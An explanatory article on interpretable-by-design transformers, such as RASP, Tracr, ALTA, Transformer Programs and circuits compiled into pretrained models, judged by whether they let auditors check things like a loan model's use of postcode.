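# Can neural networks with program structure be audited by design?

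## What auditable by design means, and the argument for it

A neural network is auditable by design when it is built so that an outside examiner can answer questions about it from its own parts, without a second model or a reconstruction made after training. Most networks in use are not built this way. Engineers choose the network's overall shape and training data, then an optimisation procedure sets millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody decides what any single weight is for. To learn how such a network reaches its answers, researchers have to study it after training. A smaller line of research constrains the network before or during training, in the hope that the finished model can be read as a program, a set of named modules or a small wiring diagram.

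Suppose a bank uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans, and a regulator wants to know whether the network uses the applicant's postcode. This matters because postcode often correlates with race, so a network that never receives an applicant's race can still treat racial groups differently.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) under constraints that allow them to be converted automatically into Python code with identical behaviour. Every internal quantity in such a model is a named variable, and the code shows which variables each function takes as input. Their models sorted lists and labelled names in text rather than judging loans. In a loan model built this way, with one variable for each field on the application form, an auditor could search the code for the postcode.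 If no function takes that variable as an input, the model does not use it for any applicant. If a function does, the auditor can search for the variable that function writes, and repeat this until the trail reaches the decision or stops. A model that ignores postcode might still use the applicant's university to the same effect. The code would show that too, but the auditor would have to check for it.

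A standard transformer has no such listing. The regulator can submit the same application twice with different addresses and compare the results. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) ran a close version of this test. It gave four open language models two versions of each of 8,373 real US mortgage applications, differing only in the neighbourhood's relative income and share of minority residents. Llama-3.1-8B denied one group of New York applications 54.7 percent of the time when the neighbourhood was mostly Hispanic and 34.0 percent of the time when it was mostly White. Mistral-7B's decisions barely changed. But when it denied both versions, it tended to give more reasons for the one with the minority neighbourhood, and those reasons determine what an applicant must fix before reapplying. An auditor who compared only approvals would have found little wrong with Mistral-7B.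 A swap test covers only the inputs someone tried and the outputs someone compared, and it doesn't show how the address affected the result.

A model can approve two groups at similar rates and still represent them differently inside. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma-3-12B model 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. Approval rates were almost equal, at 27.13 and 27.27 percent, but the average difference between the model's internal states for the two groups grew from layer to layer. When the researchers multiplied that difference by up to forty and added it back in the middle layers, the model refused nearly all of 32 applications with White names that it had originally approved. This shows that the signal can change decisions, but such a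 large change takes the model well outside its normal range, so it is still unknown whether the signal affects decisions about ordinary applicants. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, second networks that break a model's internal states into separate features, and found no feature for race. Either the information was spread over many features or the autoencoders were too small to isolate it.

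Proxies raise the same difficulty. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) traces race through the 32 layers of a language model as it processes loan applications, and reports a strong signal at the name of the applicant's university and almost none at the other words. This is useful, but it shows how strong the signal is at each word, and the regulator still has to turn that into a yes or no answer.

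### Inside a standard transformer

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does the following to the vectors x:

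x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention step consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head computes three shorter vectors from the vector at each position, called the query, the key and the value. It scores the query at one position against the keys at the others, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the stream. In the loan example, a head can carry information from the postcode's position to the last position, where the model must produce "approve" or "deny". The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each (such as setting negative numbers to zero), and uses a second matrix to bring the result back to the original size. The entries of the longer list are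 the neurons.

Every part adds its output to the same stream, so the vector at any layer equals the initial vector plus everything the earlier parts have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internals of neural networks, treats this additive form as one of the properties that make it possible to analyze transformers. But the stream has no labelled slots. A head can read the whole vector, and Friedman and colleagues point out that different heads may write to the same region of it, which makes it hard to tell which earlier part produced the information a later part uses.

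If each feature of the input had its own dimension, an auditor could find the number for the postcode and watch it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network can instead store more features than it has dimensions. In one experiment, a very small network was trained to store five features in two dimensions. When all five occurred often, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Directions that are not at right angles interfere, so one active feature looks like a weak trace of its neighbours. When features are rare, this interference does little harm, because two of them seldom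 occur together and the non-linear step filters out small traces. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a space of many dimensions has room for far more features.

Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It would explain why single neurons so often respond to unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. It also names rare features as the natural candidates for superposition, and a particular postcode is presumably one of these. An auditor who found a neuron that responds to that postcode could not conclude that the neuron is about postcodes, and switching it off would disturb whatever else it helps to store. Superposition is well established in toy networks, but Barez and colleagues stress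 that it remains a hypothesis about large language models.

### Audits, explanations and faithfulness

In AI governance, "audit" has a broad sense. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the verification of developers' safety and security claims by third parties with deep access to non-public information. The paper proposes that auditors examine a company's security and decision-making as well as its models. It describes four levels of assurance. At the higher levels auditors rely less on what the company tells them, and the top two are not yet feasible. An audit of a model is narrower. In it, someone other than the builder answers a stated question about the model, with evidence that others can check. A readable model would let an auditor check a claim about the model by examining the model itself, but it would not help answer many of the paper's broader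 questions, such as whether the company guards its weights against theft.

Post-hoc interpretability methods explain a network whose builders did not constrain it to be readable. Some vary the input and estimate how much each part matters. Others train a small classifier to detect a concept in the network's internal states, or change those states and observe the output, as Tripathy and Buckmann did.

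The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known general case against relying on such explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019). She criticises building a second model to explain a first. Her central example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race could reproduce the predictions of a tool that uses only age and criminal history. Nobody outside the company can say for certain whether COMPAS is such a tool, which is part of Rudin's complaint.

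A faithful description has to match the computation the model performs, as well as its outputs. In the bank's case, an explanation would be unfaithful if it cited income when the model looked only at postcode.

Rudin also argues that an explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be the same model, so nobody would need the original. If it matches 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the user does not know which cases. This argument is hard to answer when the explanation stands in for the whole model. It is weaker against narrower findings such as "this model does not use postcode", which can be exactly true without reproducing the model. It is also weaker against methods that alter the network's own parts and record what happens, because they do not use a substitute for the model.

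Her other objections are practical. A heat map that marks which parts of an image influenced a classifier can be almost identical for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", so a user cannot learn from it why the classifier chose either. A judge who cannot see how COMPAS works may not know that it leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and so cannot sensibly correct for it. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person. If 1 percent of entries had typing errors, about 73 percent of forms would contain at least one, assuming the errors are independent.

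Rudin's alternative is to train models under constraints that keep them readable. For the Florida data on which researchers have studied COMPAS, an algorithm called CORELS produced a complete model of three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, put the approach in general form. The builder looks for the model that minimises

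average prediction error + C × (penalty for being hard to read)

and may add hard limits on the model's form. The number C sets how much error the builder will accept for readability, and what counts as readable depends on the field. They make no promise that people will trust the result; a readable model lets users decide whether to trust it, and some will decide against.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. The strongest evidence for this proposal comes from tables with meaningful columns, such as age and prior arrests, where three rules can be enough. Text has no such columns, and nobody has a language model that simple. Extending Rudin's argument to transformers requires finding constraints that make a large network similarly readable.

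### Form and meaning

The available constraints affect a network in quite different ways. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, April 2026) sorts the designs for language models by five principles.

| Principle | What the builders constrain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | The operations, so that each has a mathematical form a person can inspect | Additive models, which sum one curve per input |
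| Concept alignment | The internal units, so that each stands for a concept people can name | Concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts first and the answer from the concepts |
| Representational decomposability | The internal space, so that different factors stay apart | Backpack language models, which add up fixed vectors for the senses of each word |
| Explicit modularization | The division of labour, with a router that selects modules for each input | Mixture-of-experts models |
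| Latent sparsity induction | The connections or activations, so that few are in play | Transformers trained with most weights at zero |

The appeal is easiest to see in an additive loan model, where postcode has its own curve. If the curve is flat, postcode makes no difference. Gao and colleagues group the five families together because their readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so changing those parts changes the output. They also include designs with a side channel, in which some information bypasses the readable parts to preserve performance. An auditor would want to know about the side channel first, because postcode could affect the decision through it.

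All of these designs have program structure to some degree, meaning an explicit division of the network into parts with stated inputs, outputs and operations. Such a division might give an auditor the model's form, its meaning, or both. The form is which parts exist and what each may read and write. The meaning is what each part actually computes after training.

A sample program from Friedman and colleagues uses two attention heads to recall which number followed a given letter earlier in a sequence. The code for one head pairs most positions with the position just before, and stores the token found there in a variable automatically named "attn_1_output". The code for the other head takes a letter, finds a place where "attn_1_output" holds the same letter, and copies the token at that place. The code explicitly shows the two heads and the variables each one takes in, but a reader has to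 work out what the variables mean. The name "attn_1_output" identifies the value's source but not its meaning. The obvious label, "previous token", would be slightly wrong, because the code also pairs position 9 with position 0.

In this case the code determines the meaning, because it specifies every input and every result. In other designs the builder specifies only the form. For example, a router may send each input to one of eight modules, and one may be labelled the income module, but the weights inside it are still as hard to read as those of any other network. Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between structural constraints, such as sparsity and modularity, and semantic constraints, which tie units to concepts chosen in advance. They reserve the term "interpretable by design" for the structural kind, partly because a fixed list of concepts cannot reveal a feature that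 nobody thought to include. Gao and colleagues apply the term to both kinds.

A faithful description can describe an incorrect model. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) reports learned programs that got every sampled test sequence right but failed on other inputs. Their code described the faulty computation exactly, which is useful to an auditor.

### The argument in five premises

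The case for auditable design runs from the structure of a model to the quality of an audit. Its advocates seldom set it out in full, but it needs all of the following:

1. An auditor can write out the trained model exactly, as a list of parts and the connections between them.
2. Each part does what its name or its code tells a reader it does.
3. The exact listing and the match between names and behaviour hold after training, and go on holding after later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a new use).
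4. The cost in capability and computing power is bearable.
5. Audits of such a model are better than audits of a standard model that auditors read with post-hoc tools.

If all five are true, then builders who expect an audit, and regulators who can require one, have good reason to prefer such models.

The premise about an exact listing is literally true of every network, since a file of weights is already a complete list of parts and connections. The premise supports the argument only if the listing also rules out some connections. In a Transformer Program, each head reads one variable as its key, one as its query and one as its value, so the listing rules out all the others. The listing of a standard head rules out almost nothing, because the head can read from the entire residual stream. When a listing does rule out connections, an auditor can answer some questions from the structure alone.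 For example, if no chain of connections leads from the postcode to the decision, the postcode has no effect on the decision, whatever the parts in between compute. This is useful because tests on a sample of inputs can show that a model does something but not that it never will.

When a connection exists, the auditor needs the premise about names and code. Suppose the postcode feeds a module called "regional house prices", which feeds the decision. The bank may be allowed to consider house prices but not race. The wiring would be the same whether the module estimated house prices or race, so the auditor has to know what the module computes.

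The argument needs a separate premise that the match survives training, because training can break it. Training lowers prediction error, and if the error falls further when the house-price module also carries information about who lives in the area, nothing in ordinary training prevents the module from doing so. The match could also break after an auditor has approved the model, if a bank fine-tunes it on its own customers.

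Whether anyone will build these models depends on what trade-offs auditability requires. Rudin considers it a myth that readability necessarily reduces accuracy, while Gao and colleagues attach a trade-off to each of their five principles, usually less expressive power or more difficult training.

The claim that the audits are better depends on what they are compared with, so it could be false even if the rest of the argument is true. The alternative to reading a printed program is examining a standard transformer with the best tools available, and those tools keep changing. The two approaches can also be combined, and Gao and colleagues suggest using post-hoc tools to check whether a model built to be readable computes what its structure indicates. A fair comparison would give two groups of auditors the same question about two models of similar ability, only one of them built to be readable,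 and measure how often each group answered correctly and how long it took.

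## Programs compiled into transformer weights

The most direct way to get a network that matches its description is to write the description first, as a program, and have a compiler calculate weights that carry it out, without any training. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models and compilers, calls this technique "neural compilation". The listing of such a model is exact, and each part computes what its code specifies, so the premises about the listing and about names hold from the start. The program must be written in a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer, because ordinary languages allow steps that a fixed stack of layers cannot perform.

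### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed such a language and called it RASP, for Restricted Access Sequence Processing. Its variables are sequences, each as long as the input. Two come built in: *tokens* is the input itself, and *indices* numbers the positions from 0. A program derives further sequences with a few operations:

- An element-wise operation computes the value at each position from other values at the same position, as in indices + 1. It corresponds to an MLP layer.
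- *Select* takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a yes-or-no test, such as "equals" or "is less than". It applies the test to every pair and returns a square matrix S, in which S(i, j) is 1 if the query at position i and the key at position j pass, and 0 if they fail. It corresponds to the pattern of attention in one head.
- *Aggregate* takes S and a sequence of values v, and averages the selected values for each position. It corresponds to the weighted average that a head adds to the residual stream.

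Written out, aggregate computes

output(i) = Σⱼ S(i, j) · v(j) / Σⱼ S(i, j)

and returns 0 where a row of S selects nothing. The following program reverses a word:

```
length   = 1 / aggregate(select(1, 1, ==), indices == 0)
opposite = length - indices - 1
flip     = select(indices, opposite, ==)
reverse  = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

Suppose the input is "abc". The test in the first line compares 1 with 1, which always passes, so every position selects all three positions. The sequence "indices == 0" is [1, 0, 0], counting true as 1. Its average is 1/3 everywhere, and the reciprocal gives the length, [3, 3, 3]. The second line computes the opposite index for each position: [3, 3, 3] − [0, 1, 2] − 1 = [2, 1, 0]. The third line compares these numbers with the actual positions and produces the selection matrix:

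| | Key 0 (a) | Key 1 (b) | Key 2 (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0, opposite index 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Position 1, opposite index 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Position 2, opposite index 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row selects a single position, so the average is simply the token found there, and the output is "cba".

The code also shows how large a transformer the program needs. Finding the length takes one attention step and one MLP step. The flip depends on the length, so it has to happen in a later layer, and two layers are enough. Weiss and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether two kinds of brackets balance, and it needs two layers and three heads. At each position, the program subtracts the fraction of closing brackets so far from the fraction of opening ones. The brackets balance if the result never falls below zero and ends at zero.

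The original RASP compiler worked out a program's layers, heads and attention patterns, but not its weights. To show that real transformers could run the programs, Weiss and colleagues trained some to imitate them. One task was to count, for each token, how many different tokens occur as often as it does. A transformer trained on both the correct answers and the program's attention patterns reached 99.9 percent accuracy, and its attention closely resembled the program's.

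### Tracr

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler, built at Google DeepMind, that produces the weights as well. It first turns the RASP program into a graph with one node per operation. It then lists every value that each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite. Next it translates each node separately, turning element-wise operations into MLP blocks and select-aggregate pairs into attention heads. Finally it assigns the blocks to layers in an order that respects their dependencies, lays out the residual stream and writes the weight matrices.

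A Tracr model is readable because every dimension of its residual stream has a label. Tracr gives each variable its own subspace, orthogonal to all the others, and reserves it throughout the network. A variable with a few possible values gets one dimension per value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable gets one dimension, which holds the number.

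A softmax produces graded weights, but RASP's matrices contain only 0 and 1, so Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100 to spread nearly all the weight evenly over the selected positions. The weights must also sum to one even when a row of the matrix selects nothing, so Tracr puts a special token at the start of every input, and a head attends to it when no other position qualifies.

One compiled program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled model has 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input. For the input "xacx", the MLP layer writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into a dimension labelled "is_x". An attention head then averages these values up to each position and writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 into a dimension labelled "frac_prevs". Anyone who opens the model can read both sets of values in these labelled dimensions.

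Sorting is less transparent. The program counts how many numbers are smaller than each one and uses that count as the number's new position, so 30, 10, 20 have counts of 2, 0 and 1. Attention computes averages, so it cannot count directly. Tracr instead makes the head attend to the start token and the w smaller numbers, with a value of 1 for the start token and 0 for the rest. The average is 1/(1 + w), and the next MLP layer recovers w from it. The source code represents all of this as a single operation called "selector_width". A person reading the weights would therefore find a reciprocal that does not appear in the program, even though the program describes the model correctly at its own level of detail.

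Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper, including bracket checking, but had to rewrite some of them. RASP lets a programmer join two selections with "and" or "or", while an attention head makes only one comparison. They proved that one attention matrix generally cannot implement "or" when the two tests read separate variables. The programmer can first combine the variables into one, but this multiplies the number of dimensions, so two variables with ten values each become one with a hundred.

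### Loops and whole computers

The same multiplication affects Tracr's MLP layers, which store functions of several variables as tables with a row for every combination of values. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the tables with short lists of rules that cover only the cases where something changes, which in some programs shrinks the layer by many orders of magnitude. The ALTA language also allows loops, which RASP does not. All layers of an ALTA model share the same weights, so each layer repeats the same step.

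Their parity program uses this to decide whether a sequence of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. Each position starts with its own digit as its parity, and only the first is marked as done. In every layer, each position that is not done checks its left neighbour. If the neighbour is done, the position combines the neighbour's parity with its own digit (equal digits give 0, different digits give 1) and marks itself as done. For the input 1, 0, 1, the second position becomes 1 after one layer and the third becomes 0 after two. The final 0 means the number of 1s is even. A sequence of N digits takes N − 1 layers, and the rule is the same for every length.

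Shaw and colleagues used such programs to study why training often fails to find an algorithm that a transformer could represent. They proved that if part of a program could be removed without changing its answers on the training examples, the compiled model contains weights that those examples do not determine. This holds even if training also supplies the program's intermediate steps. Correct weights can therefore exist even when nothing in training leads the model to them.

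Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, compiled programs written in a different kind of language, where each program is a list of conditions and actions. Their network learns a pattern from one example in its input and applies it to new material, such as rewriting a passive sentence as a logical formula after seeing another rewritten that way. They proved that the language can express any computation, and they describe the compiled networks as "100% mechanistically interpretable" by construction. They leave open how trained language models perform the same task.

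Transformer weights can also encode a computer that can run any program. In *Loom*, Turkcan (2026) built one with 22 instructions, using eight transformer layers and 4.7 million parameters. Each pass through the layers executes one instruction. The early layers fetch it and read its inputs, the fourth subtracts, and the later ones write the result, choose the next instruction and correct rounding errors. All 22 instructions use the same subtraction layer, which Turkcan proved correct and checked on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit inputs. The computer runs programs written in a subset of C, including a 284-instruction Sudoku solver. Turkcan also describes Tzamos's seven-layer transformer, which interprets WebAssembly, a low-level language that web browsers run.

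These weights encode a machine that runs programs, but not the programs themselves. In Loom the program sits in the model's working memory, and in the WebAssembly interpreter it arrives as input tokens. If a bank ran its loan policy this way, an auditor with a complete and correct account of the weights would know how the machine subtracts and jumps, but not whether the policy uses applicants' postcodes. The auditor would also have to read the loaded program and check that nobody could replace it.

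Training can also produce an interpreter. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes a standard transformer trained on the execution steps of randomly generated programs in MicroPy, a small language. The model then executed human-written programs it had not seen in training, with every token correct. An auditor could read the MicroPy programs, but would have to rely on tests to check the interpreter because it has no source code.

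### Compiling into a pretrained language model

*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) explains why Tracr's models cannot simply be inserted into a current language model. Current models rescale the residual stream before each layer, a step Tracr leaves out. The size of this rescaling can vary more than 250-fold between tokens, so a number that one layer stores reaches the next multiplied by an unknown factor. Current models also lack the constant terms that Tracr's MLP layers rely on, and they represent position differently.

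Sah solved the scaling problem by storing a known reference value r next to each number x. Rescaling multiplies both by the same factor λ, and λx/λr = x/r, so a circuit that computes the ratio can recover x. Using this and other constructions, Sah compiled circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication into IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B without training. The circuits occupy new dimensions added to the residual stream and have less than 0.06 percent as many non-zero weights as each model.

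On 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, Granite's accuracy rose from 15.67 to 97.08 percent and Qwen's from 47.33 to 99.50 percent. Scores on general reasoning tests hardly changed, and the circuits stayed inactive on all 11,134 test inputs outside their scope. On a similar set of problems, conventional fine-tuning with 12,800 arithmetic examples reached only 42.2 percent for Granite and 61.7 percent for Qwen.

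Sah proved that the circuits carry digits correctly in 32-bit arithmetic, but the proof does not extend to the less precise 16-bit format in which such models usually run. In that format, the Granite circuit was right on 99.17 percent of problems. The source code contains nothing about number formats, so an auditor who relied on it alone would miss these errors.

An earlier version of the Granite circuit wrote its answers one digit at a time, although Granite normally writes numbers in tokens of up to three digits. With this circuit, the model's score on 60 school mathematics problems fell from 68.33 to 36.67 percent. Nineteen problems went from right to wrong, but the circuit's arithmetic was correct in 18 of them. The rest of the model had trouble with numbers in this unfamiliar format. An auditor could therefore have verified every weight in the circuit and still approved a model that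 had become much worse.

Compilation also does not make unreadable source code readable. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes two earlier projects, Qwenputer and QwenPU, which put a working processor into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B. QwenPU can run a tiny story-writing language model as a C program, but Qwen3.5-4B has to process about 25,000 tokens for each character of the story. Chawla and Dhiman instead compiled a story-writing model directly into the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, without the processor, which reduced this to one token per character.

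To make this possible, Chawla and Dhiman trained the story model under tight arithmetic limits. Each hidden neuron adds up whole numbers and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The compiled version matched the original character for character in runs of 300 characters. The story model predicts text worse than the model that QwenPU runs, with a loss of 1.145 bits per character against 0.894. The other compiled models are readable because a person wrote their source, but the source of this one consists of 5.7 million learned integers. The compiler reproduced them faithfully but did not make them easier to understand.

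### Compiled models as answer keys

So far, researchers have mainly used compiled models to test interpretability tools. They can compare a tool's explanation of a compiled model with the source program. They usually cannot tell whether an explanation of a trained network is right, because nobody knows the true algorithm.

Raw Tracr models make this test too easy. Most of their weights are zero, their features do not overlap, and each variable lines up with its own dimensions, so a tool could succeed by relying on properties that trained networks lack. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement. They also tried compressing the models through training, but one compressed model stopped encoding a variable as its program specified.

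In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) make the weights more realistic while keeping the program. They train a new transformer to match a compiled one, and assign each head and MLP layer of the compiled model a counterpart in the new one. During training they use interchange interventions, in which they run a network on one input but replace the output of one part with its output on another input. They make the same replacement in both networks and train the new one to give the same answer as the compiled one. For example, if the part of a sorting model that computes each number's position receives its values from a different list, both networks should misplace the numbers in the same way.

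This still allows parts of the network with no counterpart in the program to contribute to the computation. Gupta and colleagues prevented this with a stricter procedure, which also replaces the outputs of those parts and penalises the network if its answer becomes wrong. They trained their main models until the models passed both kinds of test on all the validation data. The weights of the resulting networks are distributed much like those of ordinary trained transformers.

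InterpBench contains 86 such models. For 85, the answer key is a compiled program. The other follows a circuit that other researchers had described in the language model GPT-2, for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the models to compare tools that search for circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts it can switch off. An earlier comparison, partly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found no significant difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, another gradient-based method, did poorly, but a refined version did about as well as ACDC.

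The ranking may not carry over to ordinary networks. Gradients in the InterpBench models were unusually small, possibly because of the strict training, and this would put gradient-based tools at a disadvantage. When Gupta and colleagues set parts outside the circuit to zero, instead of replacing their outputs, the models' answers sometimes changed. They acknowledge that the circuits, which serve as the benchmark's answer key, may not be entirely correct, although researchers generally consider zeroing an unreliable test. The models are also too small and specialised to show superposition, so the benchmark cannot test how well tools handle it.

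Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used compiled models to calibrate a test of whether two networks use the same algorithm, without having to specify the algorithm. They wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They used the InterpBench method to make 100 variants of each program, all at least 96 percent accurate, so accuracy alone could not have separated the sorting programs from the counting ones. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while sorting and counting programs scored 0.01. When Sun and Toneva then applied the test to trained language models on the "John and Mary" task, it grouped the models largely as earlier circuit studies had.

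### Programs that nobody can write

Compiled models prove that a transformer can carry out a given algorithm with a given number of layers and heads, but not that trained transformers use that algorithm. Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns of their programs with those of transformers trained on the same tasks, and the similarity varied. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) points out that the match was only partial for reversal, although reversal is among the simplest programs in the language.

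In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained a pretrained language model to carry out three RASP algorithms. They could then decode the programs' variables from one subspace of its residual stream. This suggests that a trained model can keep readable variables, but a person had already written each algorithm.

For most of what language models do, no such algorithm exists. Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model or translation system in RASP, because no programming language has been enough for that. Lindner and colleagues likewise expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model. Part of the difficulty is that RASP and ALTA programs produce definite answers, while a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The larger difficulty is that people cannot state the rules they follow when they write or translate.

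People who can state the rules rarely need a neural network. A bank with a three-rule loan policy can run it as ordinary code, which an auditor can read. Compilation is more useful when a stated rule has to work inside a learned model. Turkcan proposes compiling safety-critical checks into the layers of a perception model, and Sah's compiled arithmetic circuits already work inside language models. But an auditor can check less than a thousandth of the weights in Sah's models against a written program. If such a model also decided on loans, any influence of postcode would most likely lie in the weights the auditor can't check this way.

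## Transformers trained so that they can be printed as programs

The Transformer Programs of Friedman and colleagues learn an algorithm through training and can then be converted into code, whereas a compiler needs a program that someone has already written.

### Constraints that make a model printable

Much like a Tracr model, a Transformer Program gives each variable with k possible values its own block of k dimensions in the residual stream. The program starts with two variables, the token and its position.

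In Tracr, the source program determines which variables a head reads. Here training determines it, through switches called gates. A head has one gate each for its key, its query and its value. If the stream holds m variables, a gate is a list of m numbers, of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. With three variables in the stream, the gate (0, 1, 0) reads the second and ignores the others. A standard head multiplies the whole stream by a matrix of arbitrary numbers, which can mix everything together. In a Transformer Program that matrix is a stack of m square blocks,

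W = [π₁I; π₂I; …; πₘI]

where π₁ to πₘ are the entries of the gate and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the stream by W copies the selected variable unchanged and drops the rest.

Each head writes its output to a new block at the end of the stream, so no later part can overwrite it. With L layers of H heads each, the final width of the stream is

(2 + L × H) × k

where the 2 stands for token and position. A model with two layers, one head per layer and k = 10 therefore ends with (2 + 2 × 1) × 10 = 40 dimensions: ten for the token, ten for the position and ten for the output of each head.

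A further constraint fixes the rule a head applies to the variables it reads. Each head has a predicate matrix P, a square table of 0s and 1s with a row for every query value and a column for every key value. Each row contains exactly one 1, so each query value pairs with a single key value. The attention score between two positions is just an entry in this table:

S(i, j) = P(query value at i, key value at j)

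The head then attends to only one position, which researchers call hard attention. If several positions match, it takes the nearest, and if none match, it takes the first token in the sequence. Hard attention keeps the output to one of the k values, whereas a standard head would average values and could produce a mix of "a" and "c", which is not a token.

An MLP layer in these models reads two variables and writes one, using a small neural network that is no easier to read than any other. But if each variable has k possible values, there are only k² possible inputs, so a computer can run the network on all of them and print the results as a lookup table. With k = 8, the table has 64 entries and replaces the weights without any loss. As with Tracr's tables, this works only when there are few possible inputs.

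Hard attention cannot count, so Friedman and colleagues added another kind of head that sums the values at all matching positions. If this head reads a variable that equals 1 everywhere, the sum is the number of matches. The sums are whole numbers within a known range, so any MLP layer that reads them can still be written as a lookup table.

The final step is less like a program. A linear classifier adds up a score for each possible answer,

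score(answer) = Σ w(answer, value of v), summed over all variables v

and the answer with the highest score wins. The weights w are ordinary decimal numbers. In slides for a conference talk, Friedman and colleagues describe the whole model as a discrete feature extractor followed by a continuous feature classifier. The conversion is still exact, because the code can include the table of weights. But a reader who wants to know why the model gave an answer has to add up votes from many variables.

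### Training a network made of choices

Ordinary training adjusts each weight by a small amount in the direction that reduces the error. This doesn't work for a gate that must be 0 or 1, because the gate can't change by a small amount. Trying every setting is also impractical, since a single predicate matrix with k = 10 has 10¹⁰ possible settings.

Friedman and colleagues use a technique called Gumbel-Softmax to get round this. For every choice, the model keeps a score zᵢ for each option. At each training step it adds random noise gᵢ to the scores, divides by a number τ called the temperature, and converts the results into weights that sum to one:

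yᵢ = exp((zᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Suppose a gate has two options, with scores of 1.0 and 0.5 after the noise. At a temperature of 3 the weights are 0.54 and 0.46, so the head reads a blend of both variables. A small change in a score changes the blend slightly, which lets training adjust the scores in small steps. At a temperature of 0.1 the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, and at 0.01 they are almost exactly 1 and 0. Training gradually lowers the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01, so the head ends up reading effectively one variable. The noise makes the model try options that do not yet have the highest score.

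After training, Friedman and colleagues keep the highest-scoring option for every choice and convert the resulting model into Python. The code exactly matches this final model, though not the blended network used during training.

### A program for letters and numbers

The model with 40 dimensions produced the letter-and-number code described earlier. Its input is a start token followed by alternating letters and numbers. At each letter, the model must give the number that followed the same letter earlier, or answer "unknown" if the letter is new. After "c 3 a 1 c", for example, the answer is 3. Friedman and colleagues used four letters, four numbers and sequences of ten tokens, and the program made no errors on the test set.

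The head in the first layer is a copying head. It uses positions as both keys and queries, and copies the token it finds. Friedman and colleagues print its rule as a series of entries like this one, which sends position 4 to position 3:

```
if q_position in {4}:
    return k_position == 3
```

The copying head thus stores the preceding token in the variable "attn_1_output". The head in the second layer is a matching head. Its query is the current token and its key is "attn_1_output":

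```
if token in {"c"}:
    return attn_1_output == "c"
```

For the example, the variables take these values:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | c | 3 | a | 1 | c |
| Output of the copying head | start | start | c | 3 | a | 1 |
| Output of the matching head | start | start | start | start | start | 3 |

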